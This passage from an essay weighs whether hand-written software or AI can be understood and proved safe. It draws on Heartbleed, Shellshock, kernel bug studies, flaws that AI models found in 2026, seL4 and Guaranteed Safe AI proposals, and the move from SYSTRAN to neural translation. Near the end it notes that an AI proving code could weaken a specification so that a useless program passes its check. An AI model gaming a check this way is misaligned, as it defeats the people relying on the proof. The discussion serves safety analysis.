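2. The second computer stores the message in its memory.
3. It then copies that number of bytes from memory, starting where the message starts, and sends them back.

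If the message is "lamp" and the number is 4, the reply is "lamp". But the software-security company Synopsys explains that OpenSSL did not check whether the number matched the length of the message. An attacker could send "lamp" with the number 60,000, and the server would return "lamp" followed by the next 59,996 bytes in its memory, possibly including passwords or the site's secret keys. One request could reveal up to 64 kilobytes, according to Vulners' *Internet Bug Bounty*, and the attacker could send any number of requests.

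Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student who had helped write the heartbeat standard, wrote the code. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed it and added it on 31 December 2011. Neel Mehta of Google reported the fault on 1 April 2014, more than two years later. The repair came out on 7 April. Invicti, a web-security company, calls the repair as trivial as the bug, since it only added a check that made OpenSSL ignore a heartbeat if the stated and actual lengths differed.

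Any C programmer could read the faulty lines, but to find the fault they had to notice that a line was missing and remember that the payload's claimed length came from an unknown sender. The programmer had named the variable holding that length "payload", which didn't help.

But few people were reading OpenSSL's code. Digital Trends counted 11 people responsible for the project, most of them volunteers and only one full-time. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, thought the mystery was why this had not happened more often. Heartbleed is therefore weak evidence about what a large team of careful readers would miss, although one expert had reviewed the change that introduced the bug.

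### Shellshock

Shellshock lasted much longer. Bash is a program that runs typed commands on Linux and similar systems. One copy of Bash can pass a function, a short named procedure, to another copy through an environment variable, which is a named piece of text that a program hands to the programs it starts. Stéphane Chazelas (2014), in *Re: Shellshock timeline*, dates the fault to August 1989 and describes the code as very simple. Bash replaced the equals sign in the variable with a space and ran the result as a command. For example, it turned

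greet=() { echo hello; }

into

greet { echo hello; }

which defines a function called "greet". But Bash did not stop at the closing brace. If somebody had added a command to delete a file after the brace, Bash would have defined the function and then deleted the file.

In 1989 this did little harm, because the people who could set these variables could usually run commands anyway. In the 1990s, web servers began to copy parts of visitors' requests, such as the browser's name, into environment variables, and some then started Bash. A visitor to such a server could send an empty function followed by a command as the browser's name, and the server would run the command.

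Nobody had changed the faulty lines in Bash. They became dangerous because other people wrote web servers that passed it text from strangers. Someone who understood the lines perfectly in 1989 could have predicted what Bash would do with any given text, but not that strangers would one day supply it. The fault lasted 25 years, until Chazelas found it in 2014, but readers could have recognised the danger from the web for only part of that time.

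### Bug lifetimes in the Linux kernel

Famous faults are a poor guide to how long faults usually last. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured how long faults last in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers and all Android phones. When kernel developers repair a fault, they often add a tag naming the earlier change that caused it. Qu used the tags from April 2005 to January 2026 to identify 125,183 pairs of a fault and its repair, and calculated the time between the two.

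Bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57 per cent within a year, but 13.5 per cent lasted more than five years, and 4.2 per cent, about 5,000 bugs, lasted more than ten. The oldest, in code for configuring network cards, lasted 20.7 years.

These figures omit undiscovered bugs and most known fixes, since only about 28 per cent of the changes that mention a fix have the tag. Qu also reports that the share of bugs fixed within a year rose from zero for those introduced in 2010 to 69 per cent for those introduced in 2022, and regards this as real progress. The zero is hard to believe, since it would mean that developers fixed none of the 1,033 bugs from 2010 within a year. Kernel developers did not describe the tag in their written guidelines until 2014, so a fix made in 2011 would usually have lacked it. The average could therefore be too high or too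 low, but thousands of faults almost certainly survived for a decade.

Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average, the longest of the kinds of bug that Qu compared. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities gets to shared data first. For example, one part of the kernel may check that a device is ready, and another may switch it off before the first part uses it. Each part can look correct by itself, as the second-disk rule did in the cabinet example.

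Bugs in graphics code lasted 1.4 years on average, while those in drivers for the CAN bus, a network that connects the components of a car, lasted 4.2 years. Qu suggests that the difference comes from automated testing, in which a program feeds the code huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anyone can read both kinds of code, so if Qu is right, people learned about many of these faults by running the code rather than reading it. About 30 per cent of bugs were fixed by the person who had introduced them, which fits Naur's view that much of the understanding of a program stays with its authors.

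A simple mistake can survive for years if it causes trouble only in an unusual situation. One such bug lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. When someone lists a computer's network connections, the kernel works in batches and keeps its place by holding on to the record where it stopped. It adds 1 to a count of that record's users, and it frees the record's memory when the count returns to zero. In 2006 a programmer changed this code to fix a different bug that could freeze the system. After that, if the kernel stopped at the same record twice in a row, it added 1 twice but subtracted 1 only once, so it never freed the memory. The developer who fixed the bug in 2025 could reproduce it only by running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

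A human reviewer could have noticed a clue in the 2006 change. The programmer had removed a subtraction and kept the matching addition, which is partly why a model Qu trained to flag risky changes gave this one a 72 per cent risk.

### How much paid reviewers find

Volunteers may not have looked at the right lines, but people who are paid to look can miss flaws too. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have scored well partly because they were readier to call something a flaw.

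More reviewers should help. If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding any given flaw, and these chances are all independent, one reviewer would find all seven flaws only once in 3⁷ = 2,187 attempts. Ten reviewers would all miss a given flaw with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, so between them they would find all seven about 88 per cent of the time.

Reviewers' chances of finding a fault are probably not independent, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a common flaw during a review found it after the researchers warned them it was there. They could evidently read the code well enough but had not known what to look for. A checklist may therefore help with familiar kinds of fault, but it may help less with a hand-written AGI, whose most serious faults might be of a kind that nobody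 had seen before.

### Old faults that AI systems found in 2026

AI systems can search far more code than human reviewers have time for. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one of its models to search well-known programs. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a security flaw. The model read the code to guess where a fault might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file.

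The oldest fault they describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When OpenBSD sends data over the internet, it numbers the bytes and keeps a list of "holes", the ranges of bytes that the receiver has not yet confirmed. Each confirmation covers a range of bytes. OpenBSD checked that the end of this range was plausible but did not check the start. This omission was normally harmless.

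If a single confirmation removed the only hole on the list and also made OpenBSD add a new one, the program tried to attach the new hole to one that no longer existed, and the computer crashed. This required the range to start at or before the start of the old hole, but after the last byte confirmed so far. Those conditions seem contradictory, because the last confirmed byte comes after the hole.

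A number can count as both earlier than the start of the hole and later than the last confirmed byte because the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The actual numbers go up to about 4.3 billion, but a dial numbered from 0 to 15 works the same way. One number counts as earlier than another if the shorter way from the first to the second is forwards. Suppose the hole starts at 1, the last confirmed byte is 4, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 10. Going forwards from 10 to 1 takes seven steps, so 10 counts as earlier than 1. Going forwards from 4 to 10 takes six steps, so 10 also counts as later than 4.

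OpenBSD (2026) fixed this by adding a check on the start of the range and a condition that the last hole must exist. Beside that condition, a programmer had long ago written a comment that the pointer to the last hole is "not NULL", meaning that there is always a hole there. An attacker could make that false, but a reader who trusted the comment would have had no reason to look further.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, doubts that anyone had ever triggered the 27-year-old fault in practice. The fault could only crash a computer, not let an attacker take control. Still, it had survived in a project whose developers care about security more than most.

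The model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice owns each block of the picture. It used the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owned a block, which worked because real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But if an attacker made a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice was number 65,535. The program then treated a block outside the picture as part of that slice and wrote to memory it should not have touched. The code dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when somebody reorganised the program in 2010. Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of random files without finding the fault.

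Other systems had similar results later in the year:

- Researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites. The flaws had existed for decades and let an attacker take over a server without a password. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that some sites, including certain services at Wikipedia, went offline until their owners could install the repair.
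- An AI system called Cipher found four flaws in EPICS, which controls equipment such as particle accelerators, in under four hours. They were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, according to a security specialist whom The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*, quotes.
- Google and Anthropic separately found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use for the software that starts a computer.

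In EDK II, oversized error messages from the network could overflow a fixed area of memory, letting an attacker run code before the operating system loaded. Anthropic says that maintainers revised the code four times without catching the flaw, and that auditors and automated tests also missed it (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*). But *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the part of EDK II containing the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

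There is some dispute about how original such finds are. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* argues that when Anthropic's model exploited a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, it was merely remembering a repair it had seen in its training data. MIT had made that repair to its own copy of the code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported an unrepaired copy in 2008 and used it for more than 17 years. Memory would not explain the faults in OpenBSD or FFmpeg, which nobody had reported before. The FreeBSD case is also evidence against relying on human readers, since the flaw remained there even though somebody had already found and repaired it in a public copy of the code.

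These discoveries support both sides of the argument about hand-written code. Expert readers missed serious faults for decades, including in code they had repeatedly revised, but the code contained enough information to find them. Anthropic's model found the EDK II flaw from the source code alone, without a crash record to suggest where to look. If an AI system can find a fault by reading, human readers probably lacked time, attention or the right idea, rather than access to some hidden part of the program.

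### Deep Blue's strange move

Deep Blue, the hand-written chess program whose engineers could supposedly explain every number in it, also had a bug they did not foresee. In the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, on 3 May, its 44th move made no obvious sense. According to The Conversation, one of its designers later said that a glitch had kept the program from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it had played a random one. Kasparov was already winning, and the game ended with his next move.

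Kasparov reportedly took the move as a sign of deep strategy. The writer Nate Silver has argued that it badly shook his confidence, and some people have speculated that Deep Blue won the match only because of the move. This is hard to establish, and Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, accepts that the move had an impact but thinks nobody will ever fully understand how it affected Kasparov's play. The account of the bug itself is more reliable because it comes from the people who built the program.

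If the story is right, Kasparov, one of the best chess players in history, could not tell a random move from a brilliant one by watching Deep Blue play. He had asked for its logs, which might have settled the question, but IBM did not release them until after it had retired the machine. Deep Blue's engineers had not predicted the move, but they found the cause and fixed it before the second game the next day.

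### Whether repairability answers the objection

Deep Blue's quick repair suggests that old bugs do not prove hand-written programs are opaque. A fault that survives for 27 years shows that nobody foresaw what the program would do in one kind of situation. Its maintainers may still understand the rest of it, just as a textbook's author may understand the subject even though a misprint has survived five editions.

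Programmers also understood most of these faults thoroughly once somebody had pointed them out. They could say which inputs crashed OpenBSD and why, and could prevent the crash by changing three lines. They fixed the 19-year-old Linux bug by adding one condition. Engineers can rarely explain a trained network's wrong answer this exactly, so failures in hand-written code are easier to trace and fix.

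Other repairs took more than one attempt. The first repair for Shellshock made Bash stop at the closing brace, but Bash still interpreted any variable that looked like a function. Any other mistake in how it did so could let an attacker in, and researchers found one the same day. LWN, a Linux news site, describes how Linux distributors had to update Bash, read more bug reports and update it again. For a lasting solution, the developers had to change how copies of Bash communicate with each other, so that Bash accepted functions only from variables with specially marked names. A web server would not give such a name to a visitor's text.

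Qu found that incomplete repairs were common in Linux too. In January 2024, a kernel developer noticed that some code did not check whether the lengths of several fields added up to the total it expected. He could not make the system crash but added a check anyway. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check. The 19-year-old bug came from a repair to another bug.

People may also be most likely to find and write about the faults that are easy to explain. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them almost perfectly. No such tool would detect the fault in the cabinet example, where the program runs smoothly but puts a fan in an unnecessary second cabinet. To notice that fault, somebody has to know how many cabinets the order should have needed. In a hand-written AGI, a badly chosen goal or a false assumption about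 people might not cause a crash either, and its builders could disagree about whether it was a fault at all.

### When the first failure matters

People could survive and learn from Heartbleed, Shellshock and Deep Blue's random move, as they could from XCON's mistakes, although Heartbleed may have exposed secrets that nobody could make private again. Faults can also remain in use after the code is corrected. Developers have already fixed the EDK II code, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach the machines that need it.

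A system whose first serious failure might be irreversible has to be nearly free of dangerous faults before anyone relies on it. The Linux figures give a rough idea of how hard that would be. Suppose a hand-written AGI started with 10,000 bugs that lasted as long as those in Qu's sample. After five years of use and repair, 13.5 per cent of them, or 1,350, would remain, and after ten years 420 would. If each remaining bug independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be

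1 − 0.999¹³⁵⁰ ≈ 74 per cent after five years of repair

1 − 0.999⁴²⁰ ≈ 34 per cent after ten years of repair

The starting number and the chance of disaster are invented, and a careful team might do much better on both. But other assumptions in the calculation are optimistic: that the system could run for years without disaster while people looked for its bugs, and that repairs would add no new ones. The calculation also leaves out faults like Shellshock, which become dangerous only when conditions outside the program change.

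The builders could use AI systems to search the code before switching anything on, and this would probably remove many faults that human reviewers would miss. But they would have trouble knowing when to stop searching. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and grades the severity of the worst crash each model can cause from 1 to 5. The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused only one crash at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anyone relying on the earlier models' results would have concluded that these projects had almost no severe faults left.

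## Whether mathematical proof can stand in for reading

A mathematical proof can show that a program has no bugs of a precisely defined kind, which a search for bugs cannot do, however many it finds. People who want to design an AI by hand can therefore argue that nobody needs to hold the whole program in mind, as long as somebody has proved that it behaves well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues take this argument furthest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They write that people need not understand the system or even the proof, only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. If they are right, people who cannot read an AI's code could still predict that it will never do certain forbidden things.

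### A pump with a dose limit

Suppose a hospital pump gives a painkiller and must never give more than 10 milligrams at once. If r is the dose that a nurse requests, the specification is:

for every r, dose(r) ≤ 10

The program is one line long: if r is more than 10, give 10; otherwise, give r.

The proof has two cases. If r is more than 10, the program gives 10, which is within the limit. If r is 10 or less, it gives r, which is also within the limit. Every number falls under one case or the other, so the proof covers requests that no tester would think to try. A proof checker can confirm each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

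But a pump that never gave anything would also meet this specification. To rule that out, someone could add the condition that dose(r) = r whenever r is between 0 and 10. The program meets both conditions, yet if somebody types −3 by mistake, it still sets the dose to −3 milligrams, which might run the pump backwards. A dose of 10 milligrams could also kill a small child, but neither condition takes the patient into account. The proof is correct despite these mistakes, and to find them a person has to think about pumps and patients. Studying the program will not help much.

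### What the seL4 proof covers

Real proofs can cover far more than one line. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with unrestricted control of the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe their proof that its C code does only what a specification allows.

They did this in two steps. An abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve. A second, which they generated from a working prototype, adds the algorithms and data layout. They proved first that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows, and then that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. So if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, even if the programs running on it are malicious. It also never follows a null pointer, the kind of mistake that left OpenBSD open to a crash for 27 years.

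The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, although nine of those went into general tools and research that later projects could use. At 2,000 working hours a year, the full 20 person-years come to more than five hours for each proved line.

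Student projects and a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began to verify it in earnest, and verification exposed 144 more. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. The first step of the proof had already led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, roughly half of them because of bugs in the design. Trying to prove that two descriptions agree can therefore reveal mistakes in either, but not a mistake that both share.

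A proof also helps when programmers change a system, which had caused so much trouble at Digital. Most of the work on the first step went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. For example, only the idle thread, which runs when the computer has nothing else to do, can be in the idle state. If a change breaks an invariant, part of the proof fails and the checker shows where. If someone had thought to include in the cabinet program's specification that an order with one disk drive and a fan must fit in one cabinet, the second-disk rule would have failed at once, without anyone comparing it with the other rules.

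Klein and colleagues had to do a lot of work to get this help when a change was large. A simple new request to the kernel took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. A bigger extension, which included support for interrupts, took several person-months to write and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, because the new invariants had to hold throughout the kernel.

The 2009 proof also assumed, without proof, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked, and that 600 lines of assembly code and the kernel's startup code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe extending the proof to the compiled code, so that users no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. For example, some devices can write to memory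 without going through the processor, and a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel. The project does not regard the list as a weakness, since a few small assumptions are much easier to check than thousands of lines of code.

Klein and colleagues also accept the objection a cynic might raise, that they have only shown that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. People therefore still have to read the specification, but Klein and colleagues point out that it is about a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and that its concepts are simpler.

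### Faults at the edge of the proof

Two groups of researchers have tested how reliable such proofs are. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a tool they wrote that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the results of running them. If the results differ, at least one compiler has a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

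One of the 11 was CompCert. Its developers had proved its main translation steps correct, but it mistranslated a program that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, but the translated program evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, the part that first processes the C code. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the proof applied to a processor slightly different from the real one.

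Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its middle stage, which rearranges code to run faster. They found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested. Random tests can't rule out bugs in CompCert's middle stage, but the contrast is strong evidence that the proof worked.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found much the same pattern in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

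- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server assumed that it would always receive a whole request at once, and crashed when only part of one arrived.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. One specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so a program could meet it and still take a payment twice if the network duplicated a message.

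Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols, the procedures by which the computers agree on their data. Similar unverified systems had many bugs in their protocols. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues did find bugs were usually a few hundred lines long, so careful people could have checked them by hand. In a general AI, the boundary between the proved parts and the outside world would be much larger, because the system would have to deal with people, institutions and machines that nobody has described formally.

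### What the specification has to foresee

CompCert's developers had a published standard that describes what C programs mean. Nobody has a comparable document on how an AI should behave in the world, which limits what proof can do. John Fox, who worked on AI for medicine, wrote in a 1993 paper quoted in Muehlhauser's MIRI post that a proved system can "only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate" the conditions and hazards it will meet in use.

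Fox thought this was hard even for a closed system, whose designer can in principle know everything that affects it. But all systems are open to some degree, because unpredictable things happen around them and nobody can monitor everything. Fox saw the same weakness in testing, hazard analysis and fault-tolerant design, because they all depend on the design team to predict the circumstances of use.

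Bash shows how a specification can go out of date. If someone had proved in 1989 that Bash met a specification requiring it to run any text that followed a function, the proof would still have been valid after Shellshock.

Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted, because that followed from what people had entered. A proof that Cyc's inference engine drew only valid conclusions would not have prevented the mistake. Preventing it by proof would have required a specification of what is true of statues, which is the knowledge that was missing. Proof can therefore help a lot with the inference engine of a hand-written AI system, but much less with its knowledge base, where most of the difficulty lay.

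### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues have the most developed reply to Fox. Their proposal has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically what may happen if the AI takes a given action.
2. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the AI's actions meet the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that they do not.

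In a power grid, for example, an AI might propose a schedule for the generators. The verifier would try to prove that, according to a model of the grid, the chance of overloading any line was below an agreed limit. If it could not, the grid would keep its old schedule.

The model does not have to predict everything. Suppose a driverless car's model allows a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car can then avoid the area the pedestrian could reach, which extends 6 metres in two seconds, without any theory of what pedestrians want. The model is vague, but it is correct as long as no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second.

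The authors also give a way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, an action plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this guarantees about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. People could verify a short period at a time and have the system switch to a simpler backup if the next period failed the check. But someone still has to estimate ε, and the unforeseen conditions that worried Fox are the hardest to include.

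Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, objects to the whole approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that people who use a world model still have the problem and have "just moved it around a bit", because they must now show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why.

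*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, replies that every safety approach relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people inspect them. The system can also compare what it observes with what the model allows, and hand over to the backup if they disagree. This check partly answers Fox because it can catch some events that nobody predicted. It works only if the system measures something the event affects and the backup is safe in the new situation. Stopping is usually a safe backup for a delivery robot, but not for an aircraft.

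The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that to prove a new virus harmless, people would have to simulate its effects on an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in a very simple one. The co-author replies that a much narrower check could show that a virus cannot infect people, by testing whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for a cautious check.

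The reply makes the problem much smaller, though still far from easy. But a specification this narrow leaves out other dangers. Dickson points out that people could do harm with a DNA sequence in other ways, such as by inserting it directly into a person's cells, which a check on how viruses enter cells would not cover. Somebody would have to think of each route and specify it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as an AI's work becomes more open-ended. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If the designers use something easier to measure instead, a capable AI may find actions that score well on the measure and still hurt people. One co-author concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots,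 and recommends it for subjects that scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. That limit is sensible, but a general AI would also have to work on subjects that scientists understand less well.

The proposal also gives little support for writing AI by hand. Engineers can write world models for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers could write accurate enough models of the world economy or of an AI's human users, and they expect machine learning to help. The AI itself can be a trained network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check its output.

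In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella describes a proof that a small trained network's output always stays between two limits. The method replaces each number with a range. For example, if a is between 0 and 1, it calculates that a − a is between −1 and 1, although the true answer is always 0. If the resulting range is too wide to prove the limits, the method divides the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again. Tacchella says that such a proof does not show which neurons carry out which piece of reasoning, so it lets people predict the network's behavior without making the network readable. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for such tools.

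### What cheaper proofs would save

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, which would be far too much work for most software. AI is reducing the human work needed. Proofs suit AI systems unusually well because a small checker can reject every wrong attempt, so nobody has to read the failed ones.

The British research agency ARIA, which funds work on Dalrymple's proposal, had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for it but cancelled the plan in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reported that the agency had moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

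Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilt a 16,000-line collection of programs for biologists without help, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That is almost twice the size of seL4, but the example is about writing code rather than proving it correct. Comparable figures for AI-written proofs of whole programs are hard to find.

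seL4's own costs give an idea of what such proofs could save. The abstract specification took about four person-months, and the prototype, the C code and the link between them took about two and a half person-years. If an AI had written the proof for nothing, the total would have fallen from about 23 person-years to less than three. Much of the remaining work would have been deciding what the kernel should do.

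An AI can also make a proof succeed by weakening the specification. When a proof fails, the program or the specification may be at fault, and somebody has to decide which. An AI allowed to edit both could get a useless pump through the check by deleting the condition that the pump must give the requested dose. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to understand and check carefully.

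AI can help with that too, for example by asking the pump's designers what should happen if somebody types −3, or whether the limit is safe for children. But it could not decide for them how much risk is acceptable in return for less pain. Ammann's programme leaves such choices to the people they affect.

seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines, so a specialist can read all of it. The most ambitious of the eight levels of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would cover everything that people might want in every context. It would have to include much of the common sense that Cyc's staff spent decades trying to write down, and anyone who checked it would have to work out how millions of statements combine.

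## Hand-written and trained systems on the same task

Comparing the five cabinet rules with a network of billions of weights mostly shows that small systems are easier to understand than large ones. A fairer comparison uses a task for which people have built both hand-written and trained systems. Translation, driving and the computer game NetHack are such tasks, and the hand-written programs for each were large.

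### How people built and corrected SYSTRAN

The European Commission bought SYSTRAN, a hand-written translation program, in 1976 because it could not find enough qualified translators. Wheeler (1984) recalls in *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84* that the program came with about 30,000 lines of code and 6,000 dictionary entries. Eight years later it had about 100,000 lines and roughly 105,000 entries for each pair of languages.

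The program looked up each word, decided its part of speech, worked out the structure of the sentence, and chose and arranged words in the other language. To decide whether a French word was a noun, it could check the word to the left. If that was a verb, the program ruled out a noun, so it took "son" in "je prends son" to mean "his", not "sound". But French speakers also say "je prends note", where a noun directly follows a verb. The staff kept this test and wrote a dictionary entry for "note" that overrode it.

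Exceptions like this one account for much of SYSTRAN's growth. Pigott (1984), in *The Difficulty of Developing Logical Algorithms*, counts some 550 entries for translating the English word "in" into French. The usual translation was "dans", but it became "à" before an organisation, "en" before a material such as steel, and "chez" before people or animals. Anyone who knows French can follow these entries, but there were more than 500 others.

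The staff discovered most exceptions by running real documents through the program and comparing the results with human translations. One of the first errors that Pigott (1993) remembers was "sur l'autre main" for "on the other hand", an error that a dictionary of idioms could fix. Words missing from the dictionary were harder to handle. If "radiologue" was missing, SYSTRAN changed the ending to produce "radiologist", which was correct, and marked the word as a human profession. The same rule would turn "pirogue", a canoe, into "pirogist" and mark that as a human profession too. The rule is easy to read, but a reader would have to think of a word like "pirogue" to notice the problem.

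The code was harder to read than the dictionary. Wheeler calls it opaque to all but the most experienced and dedicated readers, and the Commission paid a research group in Cambridge to write a program that annotated the code in English. Tracing became much easier once the staff had a printout showing which dictionary expressions SYSTRAN had used in each sentence. A later version also showed the expressions SYSTRAN had tested and rejected, which helps when one entry displaces another.

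Pigott writes that translators, programmers and systems experts still "constantly" had trouble predicting the overall effect of a change, and usually had to use trial and error. One person's edits could worsen a colleague's results elsewhere in the program. SYSTRAN might translate "il va de soi" correctly as "It goes without saying" one week and as "He is going from itself" the next, because somebody had been trying out an idea. From 1981 the Commission therefore gave its translators a fixed version and kept a separate one for experiments.

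SYSTRAN was useful all the same. According to Pigott, the Commission's translators could correct its output at up to five pages an hour.

### Google's 500,000 lines

Until October 2007, Google Translate used SYSTRAN's program for most languages. Google then switched to its own system, which depended much less on hand-written rules. The system was phrase-based, a method Google had used since launching the service in 2006, according to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (2016). A computer estimated which phrases corresponded to each other by going through a huge number of sentences that people had already translated. In 2016 Google began replacing this system with a neural network, starting with Chinese to English, which accounted for about 18 million translations a day.

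The best-known figure for the change comes from a 2017 talk by Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research team. In *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, Dean put the old system at about 500,000 lines of code and the new one at 500. By his account, the old system's knowledge was largely in statistical models, such as one of how often each five-word sequence occurred in English, and the code joined these models together. Google therefore did not throw out 500,000 lines of rules about language. The 500 lines exclude the network's weights and TensorFlow, the large software library that runs it.

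An engineer working on a phrase-based system can trace a bad translation to a bad phrase pair, see the score the computer gave it, and delete the pair. Predicting the system's output is already difficult, since the final choice of words depends on several models at once. The neural system's 500 lines of code describe how the network calculates, and an engineer who reads them learns nothing about French or Chinese.

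The gain in quality was large. *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) reports scores on a scale from 0 to 6, on which Google considered an improvement of 0.1 worth releasing. Translations into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish improved by 0.6 to 1.5. When someone translated a passage by Hemingway into Japanese and back, the old system produced "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude", and the new one "what the leopard was seeking at that altitude", exactly as in the original.

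The network also made mistakes that were harder to explain. It sometimes dropped words, and it translated "5 days ago" into Korean as "6 days ago", although it handled numbers better than the old system on average. Many of its translations of news began with the word "Reuters", probably because news stories in the training data often did. There was no entry that an engineer could delete to fix this, and filtering out the word would have spoiled any sentence that did begin with it.

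Schuster's team was pleasantly surprised that a single network could handle several pairs of languages. A network trained only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish examples could even translate Portuguese into Spanish.

### Tesla's 300,000 lines

Tesla made a similar change to the software that drives its cars on city streets. In the release note for version 12 of its driver-assistance system, reproduced by Not a Tesla App, the company wrote that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Earlier versions already used trained networks to recognise what the cameras saw. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* explains that version 12 also used a network for controls that programmers had previously coded.

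While demonstrating an early build of version 12, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that version 11 had code for roundabouts and that version 12 had no line that mentioned them. An engineer could therefore have looked up what version 11 was supposed to do at a roundabout, but may not have been able to predict what it would do at a busy one. Tesla has not published the code, so outsiders cannot judge how clear it was.

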